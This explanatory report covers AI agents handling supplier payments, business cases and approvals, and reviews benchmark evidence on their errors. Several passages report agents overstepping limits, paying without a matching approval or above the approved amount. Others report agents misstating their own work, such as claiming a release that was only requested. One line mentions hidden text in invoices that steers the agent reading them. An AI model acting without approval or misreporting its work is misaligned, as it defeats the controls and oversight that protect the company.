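# AI agents in back-office work: supplier payments, business cases and who answers for errors

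## What back-office AI agents do and the controls they enter

Back-office work is company administration that customers rarely see, such as buying from suppliers, checking contracts, recording and paying invoices, and preparing the figures managers use to make decisions. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades, and more recently they have begun to give some of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. One agent may read an invoice, look up the order in the company's records and add the amount to the next payment run. Another may write the business case for persuading a board to approve the spending.

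All of this work passes through controls that companies designed for people. The usual rules for approving and paying are meant to guard against careless or dishonest clerks. How well those rules work when software does the clerk's job depends on what the agents do and at which steps in the process.

### Scripts, chatbots and agents

A fixed-rule script follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it might post an invoice if the amount equals the order amount and otherwise send it to a clerk. It does the same thing every time, and it fails in predictable places, such as when a supplier changes its invoice layout. A chatbot can handle the new layout, but it only returns text, which a person then has to act on.

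An agent can read flexibly, as a chatbot does, and change things, as a script does. Alex Levine, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, made a similar distinction in an August interview (Gartner, 2026): traditional automation follows fixed rules, generative AI produces content, and agents interpret an objective, plan the steps and work across several systems. Levine concluded that the risk moves from the output to the whole process. A reviewer can read a chatbot's answer and reject it, but when an agent makes a wrong lookup early on, the error may shape every later step, and the reviewer may see only the end result.

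The two kinds of software also fail differently. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and audit associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the checks by which a company keeps its operations and accounts reliable. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts rule-based bots, which follow fixed logic, with generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong while sounding certain. COSO therefore advises companies to treat each output as a claim that someone or something must validate.

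### Orchestrators, specialised agents and the ERP system

An agent can act only where someone has given it access. In a back office, the most important access is to the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the company's central record of orders, invoices, suppliers and accounts. An agent with read access can find an order, while one with write access can post an invoice or change the bank account used to pay a supplier.

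The usual design splits this work among several specialised agents under an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides a task and assigns the parts. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), by Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee of the software company SAP, describes how this works in detail. When an event arrives, such as a new invoice, the orchestrator reads short descriptions of all the agents on the company's register and picks those that seem relevant. It then loads their full descriptions and draws up a plan that specifies which steps depend on the results of others. It writes a message to each agent, reads the reply, and either continues, sends another request or revises the plan. The paper also tests a design in which the model chooses its next call after each reply instead of planning in advance.

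The messages use a shared format, the Agent2Agent protocol. Each transfer is a handoff, in which one agent or person passes work to the next with a message or document. People in different departments also hand work over, but they can usually phone each other with questions.

*FinRobot* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this design to finance, with agents placed on top of a bank's ERP system. One agent assesses a wire transfer, another executes it, and a third answers queries about it afterwards. If a step produces an invalid result, the system tries a fallback or calls in a person.

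Dhanyamraju and colleagues argue that the specialist agent, rather than the orchestrator, should judge whether a consequential action is safe, because it holds the rules of its own field. A finance agent, for instance, should check posting thresholds and whether the right people are involved. In their design, the orchestrator should pause the task, send the approval request to the right person and resume only after an authorised answer. This is a sensible recommendation, but their experiments did not score whether an approval rule held. They used mock agents and scored how well the orchestrator chose agents, sequenced them and assembled answers.

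The same paper contains a catalogue of 200 enterprise agents, which gives a fair idea of what companies want such software to do. Dhanyamraju and colleagues count 69 agents in finance and 24 in procurement, the function that buys from suppliers. These totals are approximate, since the numbered list has 70 finance entries and the stated totals for all fields add up to 189. The finance agents include ones that detect duplicate invoices, propose payments, execute payments and forecast cash. The procurement agents include ones that compare bids, draft contracts, match invoices to orders and spot fraud. The catalogue is a research snapshot drawn from SAP's work, not an inventory of running systems. The experiments did not test the performance figures that some descriptions give, such as a match rate above 95% for incoming payments.

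SAP also sells agents of this kind. Its product page for the *Accounts Payable Assistant* lists three agents that the assistant coordinates. One processes payment requests from emails and documents and initiates payments, another gathers signals about payment risk, and the third recommends which open items to clear against each other.

### A packaging line, from proposal to payment

In an invented example, a manufacturer considers a new packaging line that costs €1.2 million. The production manager wants it because the old line keeps breaking down. The purchase needs approval, so someone writes a business case, a document that sets out the costs, benefits and risks of a proposal so that someone can approve or reject it. A business case is one kind of decision-support report, meaning any document prepared to inform someone else's decision.

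In this company an AI agent drafts the business case. The draft puts the savings at €300,000 a year, so the new line would pay for itself in four years. Finance is supposed to test the assumptions behind that figure. If the true saving were €200,000, the payback period would be six years, and the board might prefer to repair the old line. The board reads the document, asks some questions and approves it, which releases the budget and starts the payment process.

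1. Production enters a purchase request in the ERP system and cites the approved business case.
2. Purchasing collects bids and chooses a supplier. Legal checks the contract, which provides for three instalments of €400,000: on signature, on delivery, and after the line passes an acceptance test.
3. Purchasing creates a record for the supplier, including its bank details, and issues the purchase order, which states what the company is buying and at what price.
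4. The warehouse records the delivery. Engineers later record the result of the acceptance test.
5. The supplier sends an invoice for each instalment. Accounts payable, the finance team that handles suppliers' bills, compares it with the other documents and investigates anything that does not fit.
6. Finance puts the invoice on a payment proposal, a list of what to pay and when. A manager approves the list, and treasury, which looks after the company's cash and bank accounts, releases the money.
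7. Accounting compares the bank statement with the books.

The order of these steps varies between companies, and the first instalment falls due before step 4. Some steps also have a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action. For example, nobody may pay the last €400,000 until the engineers record a successful acceptance test.

At least six departments or teams work on this purchase, and none of them sees all of it. Some companies therefore appoint a process owner, a named manager who answers for the whole process across departments. This role depends on the distinction between responsibility, the duty to do a task, and accountability, the duty to answer for its outcome. The treasury employee who releases the payment is responsible for releasing it correctly, but that does not make the employee accountable for the decision to buy the line.

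### The controls and the failings behind them

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes its purpose as ensuring that one individual does not control all critical stages of a process. The rule guards against fraud, since a clerk who can create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it can also invent a supplier and keep the money. Graduate School USA's *Strengthening Compliance* gives an auditor's account of an organisation whose financial system met every regulatory requirement while one employee controlled purchasing, invoice approval and payment. The rule also guards against honest error, since people are poor at spotting their own mistakes. The accounting firm Plante Moran says in *What's at stake when organizations lack proper segregation of duties* (2019)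 that having another person check the work leads to fewer mistakes as well as less fraud.

The person who pays an invoice usually did not see the goods arrive or negotiate the price, and without a further check would have to trust the invoice. In a three-way match, accounts payable compares the purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice before paying, so that the company does not pay for things it never ordered or received. For the packaging line, the match works well for the instalment due on delivery. Only part of the match is possible for the first instalment, because there is no delivery to record, so accounts payable has to rely on the order and the signed contract.

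The match also cannot catch errors in a business case, because it tests only whether the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. If the agent overstated the savings and the board approved the line on that basis, the three documents will still agree. The payment will pass the match, and the company will have bought a machine it should not have bought.

An approval limit is the largest amount that a role may commit or pay on its own authority. It limits the damage from one person's bad judgement, such as overconfidence or a manager's enthusiasm for a pet project. Suppose the finance director may commit up to €500,000 and anything larger goes to the board. The packaging line then needs board approval, but each instalment is only €400,000. If the software checks only single invoices against the limit and nobody checks the whole commitment, the finance director could buy the line without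 the board ever seeing the purchase. An agent could accidentally split a purchase in the way people have long done deliberately to get under a limit.

The audit trail is the record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on what evidence. It exists because people forget, and because they tend to remember their own conduct too favourably. Unlike the other controls, it mostly works after the event. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which US federal managers must follow, emphasises preventive controls. Prevention matters for payments because it is much easier to hold back €400,000 than to recover it from a stranger's bank account.

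In its guidance on generative AI, COSO still considers segregation of duties in ERP systems necessary and adds to it. But segregation of duties relies on the assumption, seldom stated, that two employees know different things and make different mistakes. Two agents that run on the same language model and read the same false supplier record may well make the same mistake, even if the company has given them separate names and permissions.

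### Drafting, recommending and acting

How much this matters depends on what an agent may do without a person. An agent that drafts produces a text or calculation that someone else must finish or adopt. An agent that recommends picks an option for a person to confirm or reject. An agent that acts changes a record, sends a binding message or moves money. SAP's researchers catalogued agents of all three kinds, and several fit the packaging line.

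| Work in the example | Agent in the catalogue | What the agent does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | Value Case Creation Agent | Estimates the financial benefit of an improvement and writes an editable draft | Drafts |
| Contract (legal) | Contract Authoring | Drafts contracts with the help of a clause library | Drafts |
| Choice of supplier (purchasing) | Buying Agent | Compares quotes and proposes a purchase | Recommends |
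| Invoice check (finance) | Invoice Reconciliation Agent | Matches invoices to orders within set tolerances | Recommends, or acts if a match alone clears the invoice |
| Payment list (finance) | Payment Proposal | Proposes payments in view of cash, discounts and payment terms | Recommends |
| Payment (treasury) | Payment Execution | Pays, and chooses the timing | Acts |

The match is only approximate in places. The Value Case Creation Agent, for instance, works from records of delays and rework in a company's processes, but a business case for a machine would also need quotations and production data.

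The last column describes permissions more than technology, since the same language model can be used in every row. A setting in the ERP system or at the bank determines whether an agent only recommends an action or carries it out, and a company can change that setting in an afternoon. A buyer would want to know which permissions an agent has, but product descriptions often leave this unclear. When SAP writes that an agent initiates payments, this could mean that the agent opens a request that a manager must still approve, or that it starts a payment that goes through unless somebody objects.

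The distinction can also weaken without any change of settings. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. A manager who confirms every recommendation on a list of 200 has in effect left the decisions to the agent, even if the rules require human approval. A draft can also have a larger effect than an action. The company spends €1.2 million because of the business case, although drafting it moves no money.

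### How far adoption has gone

Software suppliers describe a future in which hardly anyone touches an invoice. SAP advertises removing touchpoints from the payment request through to the payment advice, but this sales claim doesn't show how many customers let the software go that far. The analyst firm Forrester warns that "Agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not." It considers agents most useful today for capturing invoice data, handling exceptions and matching invoices, and places fraud and risk work at an earlier stage. It also reports that many organisations already capture invoices without human involvement.

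The broadest survey is the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which 1,719 people answered in May and June. It defines agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, and it separates companies that experiment or run pilots from those that are scaling, or extending use beyond a trial.

| Use of AI agents in at least one function, 2026 | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
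|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 40% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 33% | 37% |
| No use | 27% | 41% |

Among the large organisations the share that is scaling rose from 27% a year earlier. Among the smaller ones it barely moved.

The 40% includes any company that uses agents at scale in any function, such as writing software, so it is not a figure for finance. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, in the trade publication IDM, breaks the same survey down by function. Of all respondents, 12% report scaled agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Those are the top three functions, so the share for strategy and corporate finance, which McKinsey counts together, must be lower. Purchasing and legal work appear under other headings, and the survey does not report supplier payments separately.

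Surveys of finance departments show a similar pattern, though they are harder to compare. Gartner (2025) found that 59% of finance functions used AI in mid-2025, up from 58% in 2024 and 37% in 2023. This counts AI of every kind, so a department whose staff use a chatbot to summarise reports would qualify. Agents were far rarer. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* (September 2025) found that nearly 7% of finance chiefs at large US companies had agents in live finance workflows and another 5% were running pilots.

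Those shares are a year old and have probably risen. In May, Gartner (2026) described finance departments as moving AI rapidly from experiments into production. That description drew on a March survey of 204 finance leaders, 63% of whom said that implementation had gone more slowly than expected in 2025. In the same survey, 45% of finance AI investments leaned towards productivity and only 20% towards decision quality (Gartner, 2026). This suggests that routine processing has so far attracted more money than the kind of analysis that goes into a business case, though the survey again covered AI in general. In August, Gartner still described finance teams as beginning to deploy agents.

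The evidence is thinnest on agents that act. In a July 2025 survey, PYMNTS (2025) asked the few finance chiefs already using or testing agents how much access they would grant. About 43% would allow moderate access to company systems with human approval, and none would allow substantial or full autonomy.

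## How agents handle a supplier payment and where errors enter

An agent can take over any step of a supplier payment, from setting up the supplier's record to comparing the books with the bank statement, and it can make mistakes at each one. Some mistakes show up a step or two later, but others pass every later check because those checks rely on the same wrong figure.

### Two simulated workplaces

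Much of the evidence on such mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known solutions. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7, on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. The models had to search records, agreements and emails, then move money, update files and write to people. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment and works alone. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, a simulated manager supplies information, grants or refuses approvals and changes instructions along the way. Each model tried each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. An attempt counts as a full pass only if it meets every requirement.

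These are a bank's tasks rather than a manufacturer's, so they bear most directly on approval and payment. Rupawalla, who works at Arcanum Labs, developed the tasks with help from language models, including some of those he tested. He keeps the tasks and full records private to prevent them from leaking into training data, so outsiders can't rerun the test. GPT-6.1 Sol was both one of the models tested and the main grader. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also tested, graded the same attempts and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol in about 98% of cases on whether the whole task had succeeded. That makes careless grading unlikely, though both models could make the same mistakes.

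*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) is a bookkeeping benchmark that gave nine models 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The tasks include entering suppliers' bills, reconciling accounts and explaining differences from budget. Accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks and the scoring rules.

Mercor, which built this benchmark, and its partner Ramp, which has its own accounting agent, both have commercial interests. They keep the 160 tasks private but have published ten others. They deliberately chose hard tasks, starting with 599 candidates on which leading models did well and keeping the companies whose tasks gave three of those models the most trouble. The scores therefore reflect difficult month-end work and would probably be higher on ordinary invoices.

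### Setting up the supplier

A new supplier sends its name, tax number, address and bank details, usually with supporting documents. The agent copies these into the supplier record in the ERP system and may run checks on the company. The most expensive error at this stage is a wrong bank account. Later steps don't catch it because they compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and none of these documents proves who owns the account. Bank reconciliation doesn't catch it either, because the books and the bank statement show the same payment to the same account. The company finds out when the real supplier asks for its money.

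Fraudsters target this step with forged letters announcing new bank details or invoices with altered account numbers, and both can look ordinary. A document may also contain hidden text meant to steer the language model that reads it. Companies usually protect themselves by confirming any change to bank details with a contact they already have on file, and an agent has to start that confirmation.

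Bank-World includes a task of this type, in which the agent must hold some funds and then arrange for someone to verify the beneficiary's details. GPT-6.1 Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, and Opus and Grok in one each. Holding the money is safe for the moment, but if nobody starts the verification, the payment stays on hold or a colleague under pressure from the supplier releases it unchecked.

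Agents can also overlook information in the supplier record. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to their causes, gives a worked example in which a payables agent looks up a consulting firm before paying a $45,000 invoice. The record lists the firm as approved and low-risk but also flags it for procurement review. The agent notes the approval and risk rating and moves on, because its instructions don't tell it to check the flag for invoices below $50,000. Company policy now requires the review above $25,000, but nobody has updated the instructions.

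An experienced clerk might have heard about the new policy over lunch. The agent had only the document.

### Reading and matching the invoice

An invoice arrives as a PDF, a scan or an email. The agent extracts the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and order number. An agent in the SAP catalogue by Dhanyamraju and colleagues checks for duplicates using fuzzy matching, which looks for nearly identical entries as well as identical ones.

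The three-way match usually catches a misread amount, because it will differ from the order, but may miss a misread invoice number. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent reads the number differently the second time, a search for identical numbers won't find the duplicate.

The packaging line invoices would be hard for any software to check for duplicates, because the same supplier sends three invoices for €400,000 each under the same order. Loose matching flags the genuine second instalment as a duplicate, while strict matching could let a second copy of the delivery invoice pass as the third instalment. Checking the order total would not catch the copy either, because the order still has €400,000 left on it.

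An agent can also declare a match that it has not completed. In the *TRACE* example, the agent finds an order for $45,000 with the status "approved", although the same record shows that procurement's approval is still pending and no bid is on file. Because the amounts agree, the agent concludes that the three-way match is satisfied, but nothing in the order record shows whether the consultants had done the work. This error would probably never be noticed, because the amounts agree in every record through to the bank statement and an approver who sees the word "matched" has little reason to check again.

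Direct access to the ERP system helps with part of the problem. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), an agent connected to the ERP system had an advantage on questions about unposted invoices, pending approvals and match status. The benchmark also tests written finance briefs. Every system scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for citations in these briefs, but the highest score for depth, achieved by the ERP agent, was only 0.69. A correct citation of a record is therefore weak evidence that the agent has identified what matters in it.

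Some matching rules are not written down, and only the payables staff know them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could build an agent under those conditions. The model had to interview a simulated business user to find out which invoices the user wanted a person to review, then write an agent to flag them. The researchers ran each finished agent on 60 new invoices and scored whether it flagged the right ones (60% of the mark, half of that for not missing any), named the type of discrepancy (20%) and gave a useful reason (20%).

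The researchers had each model build three agents per set-up, took the lowest of the three scores on each invoice and averaged these lowest scores across invoices. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, but only 26% when it was also told to write its own tests and improve its agent against them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it scored 55% without that instruction and 82% with it. Srivastava and colleagues found no reliable effect of the instruction across all seven tasks in the benchmark. The differences here probably reflect variation between builds.

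Two people who built agents for the same task with an AI coding assistant both scored 0.99. Over all the tasks, people's questions drew out 83% of the user's requirements, compared with 65% for the best model. The researchers work for Uniphore, a company that sells business AI, and 60 invoices is a small sample. Still, the result gives a company good reason to test the particular agent it has installed, because knowing the underlying model is a poor guide to how well that agent will screen invoices.

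### Assigning the cost to an account

In account coding, accounts payable assigns each line of an invoice to a ledger account, such as repairs, office rent or machinery. The agent uses the invoice, the order and the company's list of accounts to choose one. If it picks the wrong account, the right supplier still receives the right amount, so neither the payment nor the bank reconciliation will reveal the error.

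The first instalment for the packaging line is an advance on a machine, so it belongs among the company's assets. Suppose this supplier has only billed for repairs before, and the agent books the €400,000 as another repair. This year's profit is then €400,000 too low. Someone who compares spending with the maintenance budget will surely ask about it, but the same mistake on a €4,000 bill could stay in the books for good.

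One of the published APEX-Accounting tasks contains an error of this kind. A law firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of as costs advanced for a client. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the register of client advances with the ledger account, found zero in both, and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. But both were zero because the fees were missing from them. The model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but had not opened the contract addendum that settled how to treat them.

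Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none of the 74 came from using a tool wrongly. The models usually found the right documents but then applied the wrong rule or dropped a correct figure partway through, and better access to company data won't fix those errors.

### Approval and payment

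The agent sends the amount and the evidence to the right person for approval and waits for the answer. Rupawalla audited nine multi-turn tasks in which certain actions needed prior approval. The agent carried out such an action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of them (16%) the approval was missing or covered a different amount.

| Model | Attempts with an action that needed approval | Without matching approval |
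|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 |

In 31 of the 41 attempts, the agent had no approval when it acted, and in five it exceeded the approved amount. In the remaining five, it paid $20.47 less than the manager had approved. A company might forgive these underpayments, but the agent still changed the amount without asking again.

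Such a breach can leave little trace, as one attempt by Gemini shows. At 9:25 in the simulated day, the manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence that $51,800 was due and submitted a new request. It saw that the request was still pending but transferred the $51,800 anyway at 9:38. The manager approved the larger amount at 9:42. Anyone who looks at the file later will see that $51,800 was approved and paid, and will notice the breach only by comparing the times. Software that ties each approval to one exact payment would have blocked the transfer.

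An agent can also mistake some other document for an approval. In APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

Once it has approval, the agent needs to pay the right amount. In an equipment-financing task in Bank-World, the bank had authorised instalments of $6,720 and $4,760 to two suppliers. In five of eight attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 instead paid the full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600, overpaying by $21,320 each time. The suppliers and the debts were genuine, but most of the money was not yet due.

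Every model failed a second supplier task. The agent could pay suppliers from a credit facility of $40,000. The bank had already lent out $11,313.78 of that and committed another $21,000, which left $7,686.22. In all 32 attempts, the agent instructed payments above this limit. In 31 of them it instructed exactly $19,000, which is the amount left if the $11,313.78 is not subtracted. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced in detail, the agent had read the $11,313.78 in the loan record and then left it out of the calculation.

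In another task, the agents often deducted the same fees twice. They had to credit a merchant for two returns, less fees of $137.80 and $206.40. They could either credit the net amounts or credit the full amounts and charge the fees separately. In 27 of 32 attempts, they credited the net amounts and then charged the fees as well. In 23 of those, the merchant ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, all by Grok, the agent also ignored an earlier refund, so the merchant received too much overall. The equivalent in payables would be to subtract a credit note from an invoice and then apply the credit note again. Each entry looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to add them up to see the error.

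The grader accepted the agent's main decision in 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts, but in 173 of these (30%) the agent did not complete the actions that the decision required. In one task about the source of a customer's funds, 30 attempts judged the receipts correctly, but only one completed the task. In the others that Rupawalla inspected, the agent had confused record numbers, failed to update a draft or created follow-up tasks without linking them to the case.

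An agent in a payables department might correctly conclude that an invoice needs a credit note and then never ask the supplier for it. If this makes the payment late, the supplier will soon complain, but a missing credit note or a hold that was never placed may go unnoticed until someone pays the invoice.

A checklist of required outcomes may help agents finish the work. Rupawalla gave some agents such a list in a pilot with 16 runs. On one task, all four runs with the list completed the work item, and none of the four without it did. On the other task, the list made less difference because GPT-6.1 Sol finished the work either way. Rupawalla notes that the pilot is too small to establish the effect.

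### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares the books with outside records, mainly bank and supplier statements. The agent matches the entries and investigates any that don't match. This reveals payments that nobody recorded and recorded payments that the bank never made, but not wrong payments that the agent recorded accurately.

Checking only the total can miss errors in the same way. One Bank-World task asked agents to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In all 32 attempts, the agents paid out exactly $40,000, but in 15 they gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little.

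Agents also find reconciliation itself difficult. The best model in APEX-Accounting met only 59.4% of the scoring criteria on such tasks. Whoever does the reconciling also relies on earlier agents' records, which are not always right. In 31 of 32 attempts at Bank-World's equipment-financing task, the agent replaced a review note and dropped its statement that the supporting documents were attached for a colleague's decision. In another task, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it. An agent would make the same mistake if it reported an invoice as paid after only sending the payment request. Such errors become more likely when work passes between departments.

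### Paying €800,000 instead of €400,000

Suppose the packaging line has arrived, the company has already paid the first €400,000, and the supplier sends a correct invoice for the second instalment. The agent opens the order, sees that €800,000 is outstanding and pays all of it. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake on a smaller scale with the two equipment suppliers.

| Check | Does it catch the error? | Why |
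|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | No | The order, the delivery record and the invoice are all correct |
| Payments against the order total | No | The payments add up to exactly €1.2 million |
| Duplicate search | No | There is only one invoice and one new payment |
| Approval limit of €500,000 | Perhaps | It works if the software tests each payment and ignores the board's earlier approval of the order |
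| Blocker until the acceptance test | Perhaps | It works if it covers the last €400,000 itself, but not if someone attached it to the third invoice, which does not exist yet |
| Payment against the amount due on the invoice | Yes | €800,000 is more than €400,000 |
| Bank reconciliation | No | The books and the bank statement both show €800,000 |
| Supplier's statement | Yes, but late | It shows that the company has paid €400,000 too much |

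The comparison with the amount due is the only check in the table that reliably stops the payment. Companies often have this check by default, because the ERP system takes the amount in the payment run from the invoice. An agent bypasses it if it can enter an advance payment manually or type an amount into the bank's website. If the agent sends two payments of €400,000 instead of one combined payment, each would also be below the approval limit.

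The supplier would probably return the money or keep it as an advance on the last instalment. But the company held back the last €400,000 to give the supplier a reason to make the line work. If the line fails its acceptance test when the supplier already has all the money, the company is in a much weaker position.

### How often the whole job comes out right

In Bank-World, the models fully passed 34% to 55% of single-turn attempts and 36.5% to 44% of multi-turn attempts. There are only 25 tasks of each kind, so the differences between models are uncertain, and none was statistically conclusive on the multi-turn tasks.

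An average of this kind hides something that a finance department needs to know. A model with a 50% success rate might solve half the tasks every time, or it might solve every task half the time. Pass^k separates the two cases. It is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly in every one of k attempts. If a system tries each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

Pass^k = the average, over all tasks, of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

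Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

For example, an agent processes two test invoices eight times each. It gets the first right all eight times and the second right four times, so its plain success rate is 12 out of 16, or 75%. For k = 2, the first invoice scores 28 ÷ 28 = 1 and the second scores 6 ÷ 28 = 0.21, so Pass^2, the average of the two, is 61%. For k = 8, the scores are 1 and 0, so Pass^8 is 50%. Pass@8, a different measure with a similar name, counts a task as solved if at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, so the agent scores 100%.

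| Model in Bank-World | Single-turn: full passes | Single-turn: Pass^8 | Multi-turn: full passes | Multi-turn: Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Grok solved 22 of the 25 multi-turn tasks at least once, more than any other model, but it did not solve any of them on every attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 14 at least once and solved five of those on every attempt.

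The drop is steeper in APEX-Accounting. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the scoring criteria on average. The highest Pass@8 was 21.5%, and no model exceeded 2.6% on Pass^8. A task has almost 14 criteria on average, and an agent that misses any one of them fails the task, so these figures don't mean that 97% of its bookings would be wrong. The companies behind these models have released newer ones since July.

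An agent's consistency matters more than its best attempt because a company processes each invoice once. The best of eight attempts would be useful only if someone checked all eight to find it. An agent that gets 99% of 10,000 invoices right still leaves 100 errors, and nobody knows which invoices contain them. If the agent always failed on invoices in foreign currency, the company could send those to a clerk, but it has no such rule to follow when errors come and go.

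These errors are also hard to find in a trial. An agent that fails on a certain kind of invoice one time in ten has a 43% chance of processing eight such invoices in a row correctly, so a company could run a careful trial, see no errors and still buy an unreliable agent.

### The case for agents

People make mistakes in this work too, and some evidence favours agents. Yang and colleagues report that their finance agents cut the invoice error rate at a mid-sized financial institution from 12.6% to 0.8% and the processing time from 2.5 days to about four hours, but these figures come from 250 employee expense claims. For wire transfers, which are closer to supplier payments, they report that processing time fell from 15 to 9 minutes and give no error rate.

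The researchers evaluated their own system and don't define what counted as an error. They redesigned the process at the same time, increasing the control points from one to three and adding automatic checks against tax systems when an employee submits a claim. Ordinary software could run some of those checks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the language model.

Benchek and colleagues also cite a Stanford survey of 277 accountants by Choi and Xie (2026), which found that AI improved the quality of their work, although the accountants worried about data security and their jobs. The survey supports giving AI to accountants, but it is much weaker support for letting an agent pay suppliers alone, because an accountant who uses AI can still correct its mistakes.

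Agents may be most useful for tedious comparisons that people skip. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which several agents do each small step and vote on the result. The system checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract with 15 line items and found an overcharge of $234.18 in the maintenance fees, about half a percent of the invoice, which a busy clerk could easily miss. During the check, one of five agents added up a column wrongly. The system called in four more agents, and they voted eight to one for the correct sum. This is a single case, reported by the system's own developers, but voting is a plausible way to catch random slips.

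Voting among agents does not help when they all make the same mistake. In Bank-World's credit-facility task, four models, each from a different company, produced the same wrong amount, $19,000, in 31 of 32 attempts. A vote among them would have approved it almost unanimously. A fixed rule that compares the payment with the available credit, without using AI, would have stopped it.

A finance director most needs to compare agents with the company's own staff, but none of these benchmarks measures how often payables clerks misread an invoice, pick the wrong account or pay twice. The 12.6% from Yang and colleagues can't be used instead, because it may largely reflect mistakes by the employees who filed the claims.

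The closest thing to a human score comes from a quality check in APEX-Accounting, in which independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch. They differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria, all in one task, which the researchers then revised. Experienced accountants can evidently do this work very well when they concentrate on one task. A payables clerk with 200 invoices left to process doesn't work that way, so the usual human error rate is surely higher. A company can measure its own rate by rechecking a sample of last year's invoices before it starts using an agent.

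## What gets lost when agents in different departments pass work on

The agents that paid wrong amounts in Bank-World could look up the whole case, but in a company with several agents, the one that releases the money often can't. When the last €400,000 for the packaging line falls due, the treasury agent probably hasn't read the contract or the engineers' test report. It decides whether to pay based on a message from another agent.

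### Why the next agent gets a summary

Agents pass on only part of what they have read, mainly because of cost. The company pays for all the text a language model takes in, the model can take in only a limited amount at once, and its accuracy often falls as the text gets longer. An agent that has read a contract, forty emails and a test report therefore passes on a few lines. Access rights also play a part, since the legal department's agent may see drafts and advice that purchasing may not. Often someone simply built the system to work this way. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a common design in which the orchestrator gets each agent's final answer but none of the searches and error messages behind it.

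Suppose the engineers have recorded in their file that the packaging line packed 52 units a minute in the acceptance test on 12 June, while the contract guarantees 60. They have also noted that the company must not pay the last instalment until the head of engineering has signed the acceptance certificate, and that the supplier has promised a new gearbox for July. An agent in purchasing condenses this for finance: "Line delivered and running. Acceptance test pending. Final instalment of €400,000 due 30 June."

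Everything in this summary is true, but it has lost a fact, a condition and the person responsible. Finance doesn't learn that the line is too slow. The condition "Do not pay before the acceptance test is signed" now reads as an update on the test, next to a due date that looks like an instruction. The summary doesn't mention the head of engineering, so finance doesn't know whom to ask. An agent can ask only if it can reach the engineers and notices that something is missing, and it has little reason to suspect a gap when the summary reads smoothly.

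### Eleven agents in six departments

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents EntCollabBench, the most direct test of how agents pass work between departments. The benchmark simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Eight agents do operational work in IT, human resources, customer service, shared services and engineering. The other three, for finance, legal and procurement, form an approval centre. Each agent has its own memory and logins, and the company's systems reject calls from agents without the right login. An agent that needs something from another department has to delegate the task by messaging an agent there.

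The benchmark has 300 tasks. In 200, the agents change records, for example by opening an IT ticket, updating a personnel case and inviting people to a meeting. In the other 100, the approval agents decide on a request under 290 rules, which the researchers extracted from the public handbook of the software company GitLab and from the EU's data protection regulation. The instructions describe a business goal, and the agents must work out who should do what. Sixty of the tasks consist of successive subtasks, and in the workflows each subtask has its own starting agent.

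A task counts as passed only if every agent did its part. For the workflows, three language models review the agents' logs and the database changes, then decide by majority vote. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators in 97 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

| Kind of task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 tasks | 62% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Single workflows | 61% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
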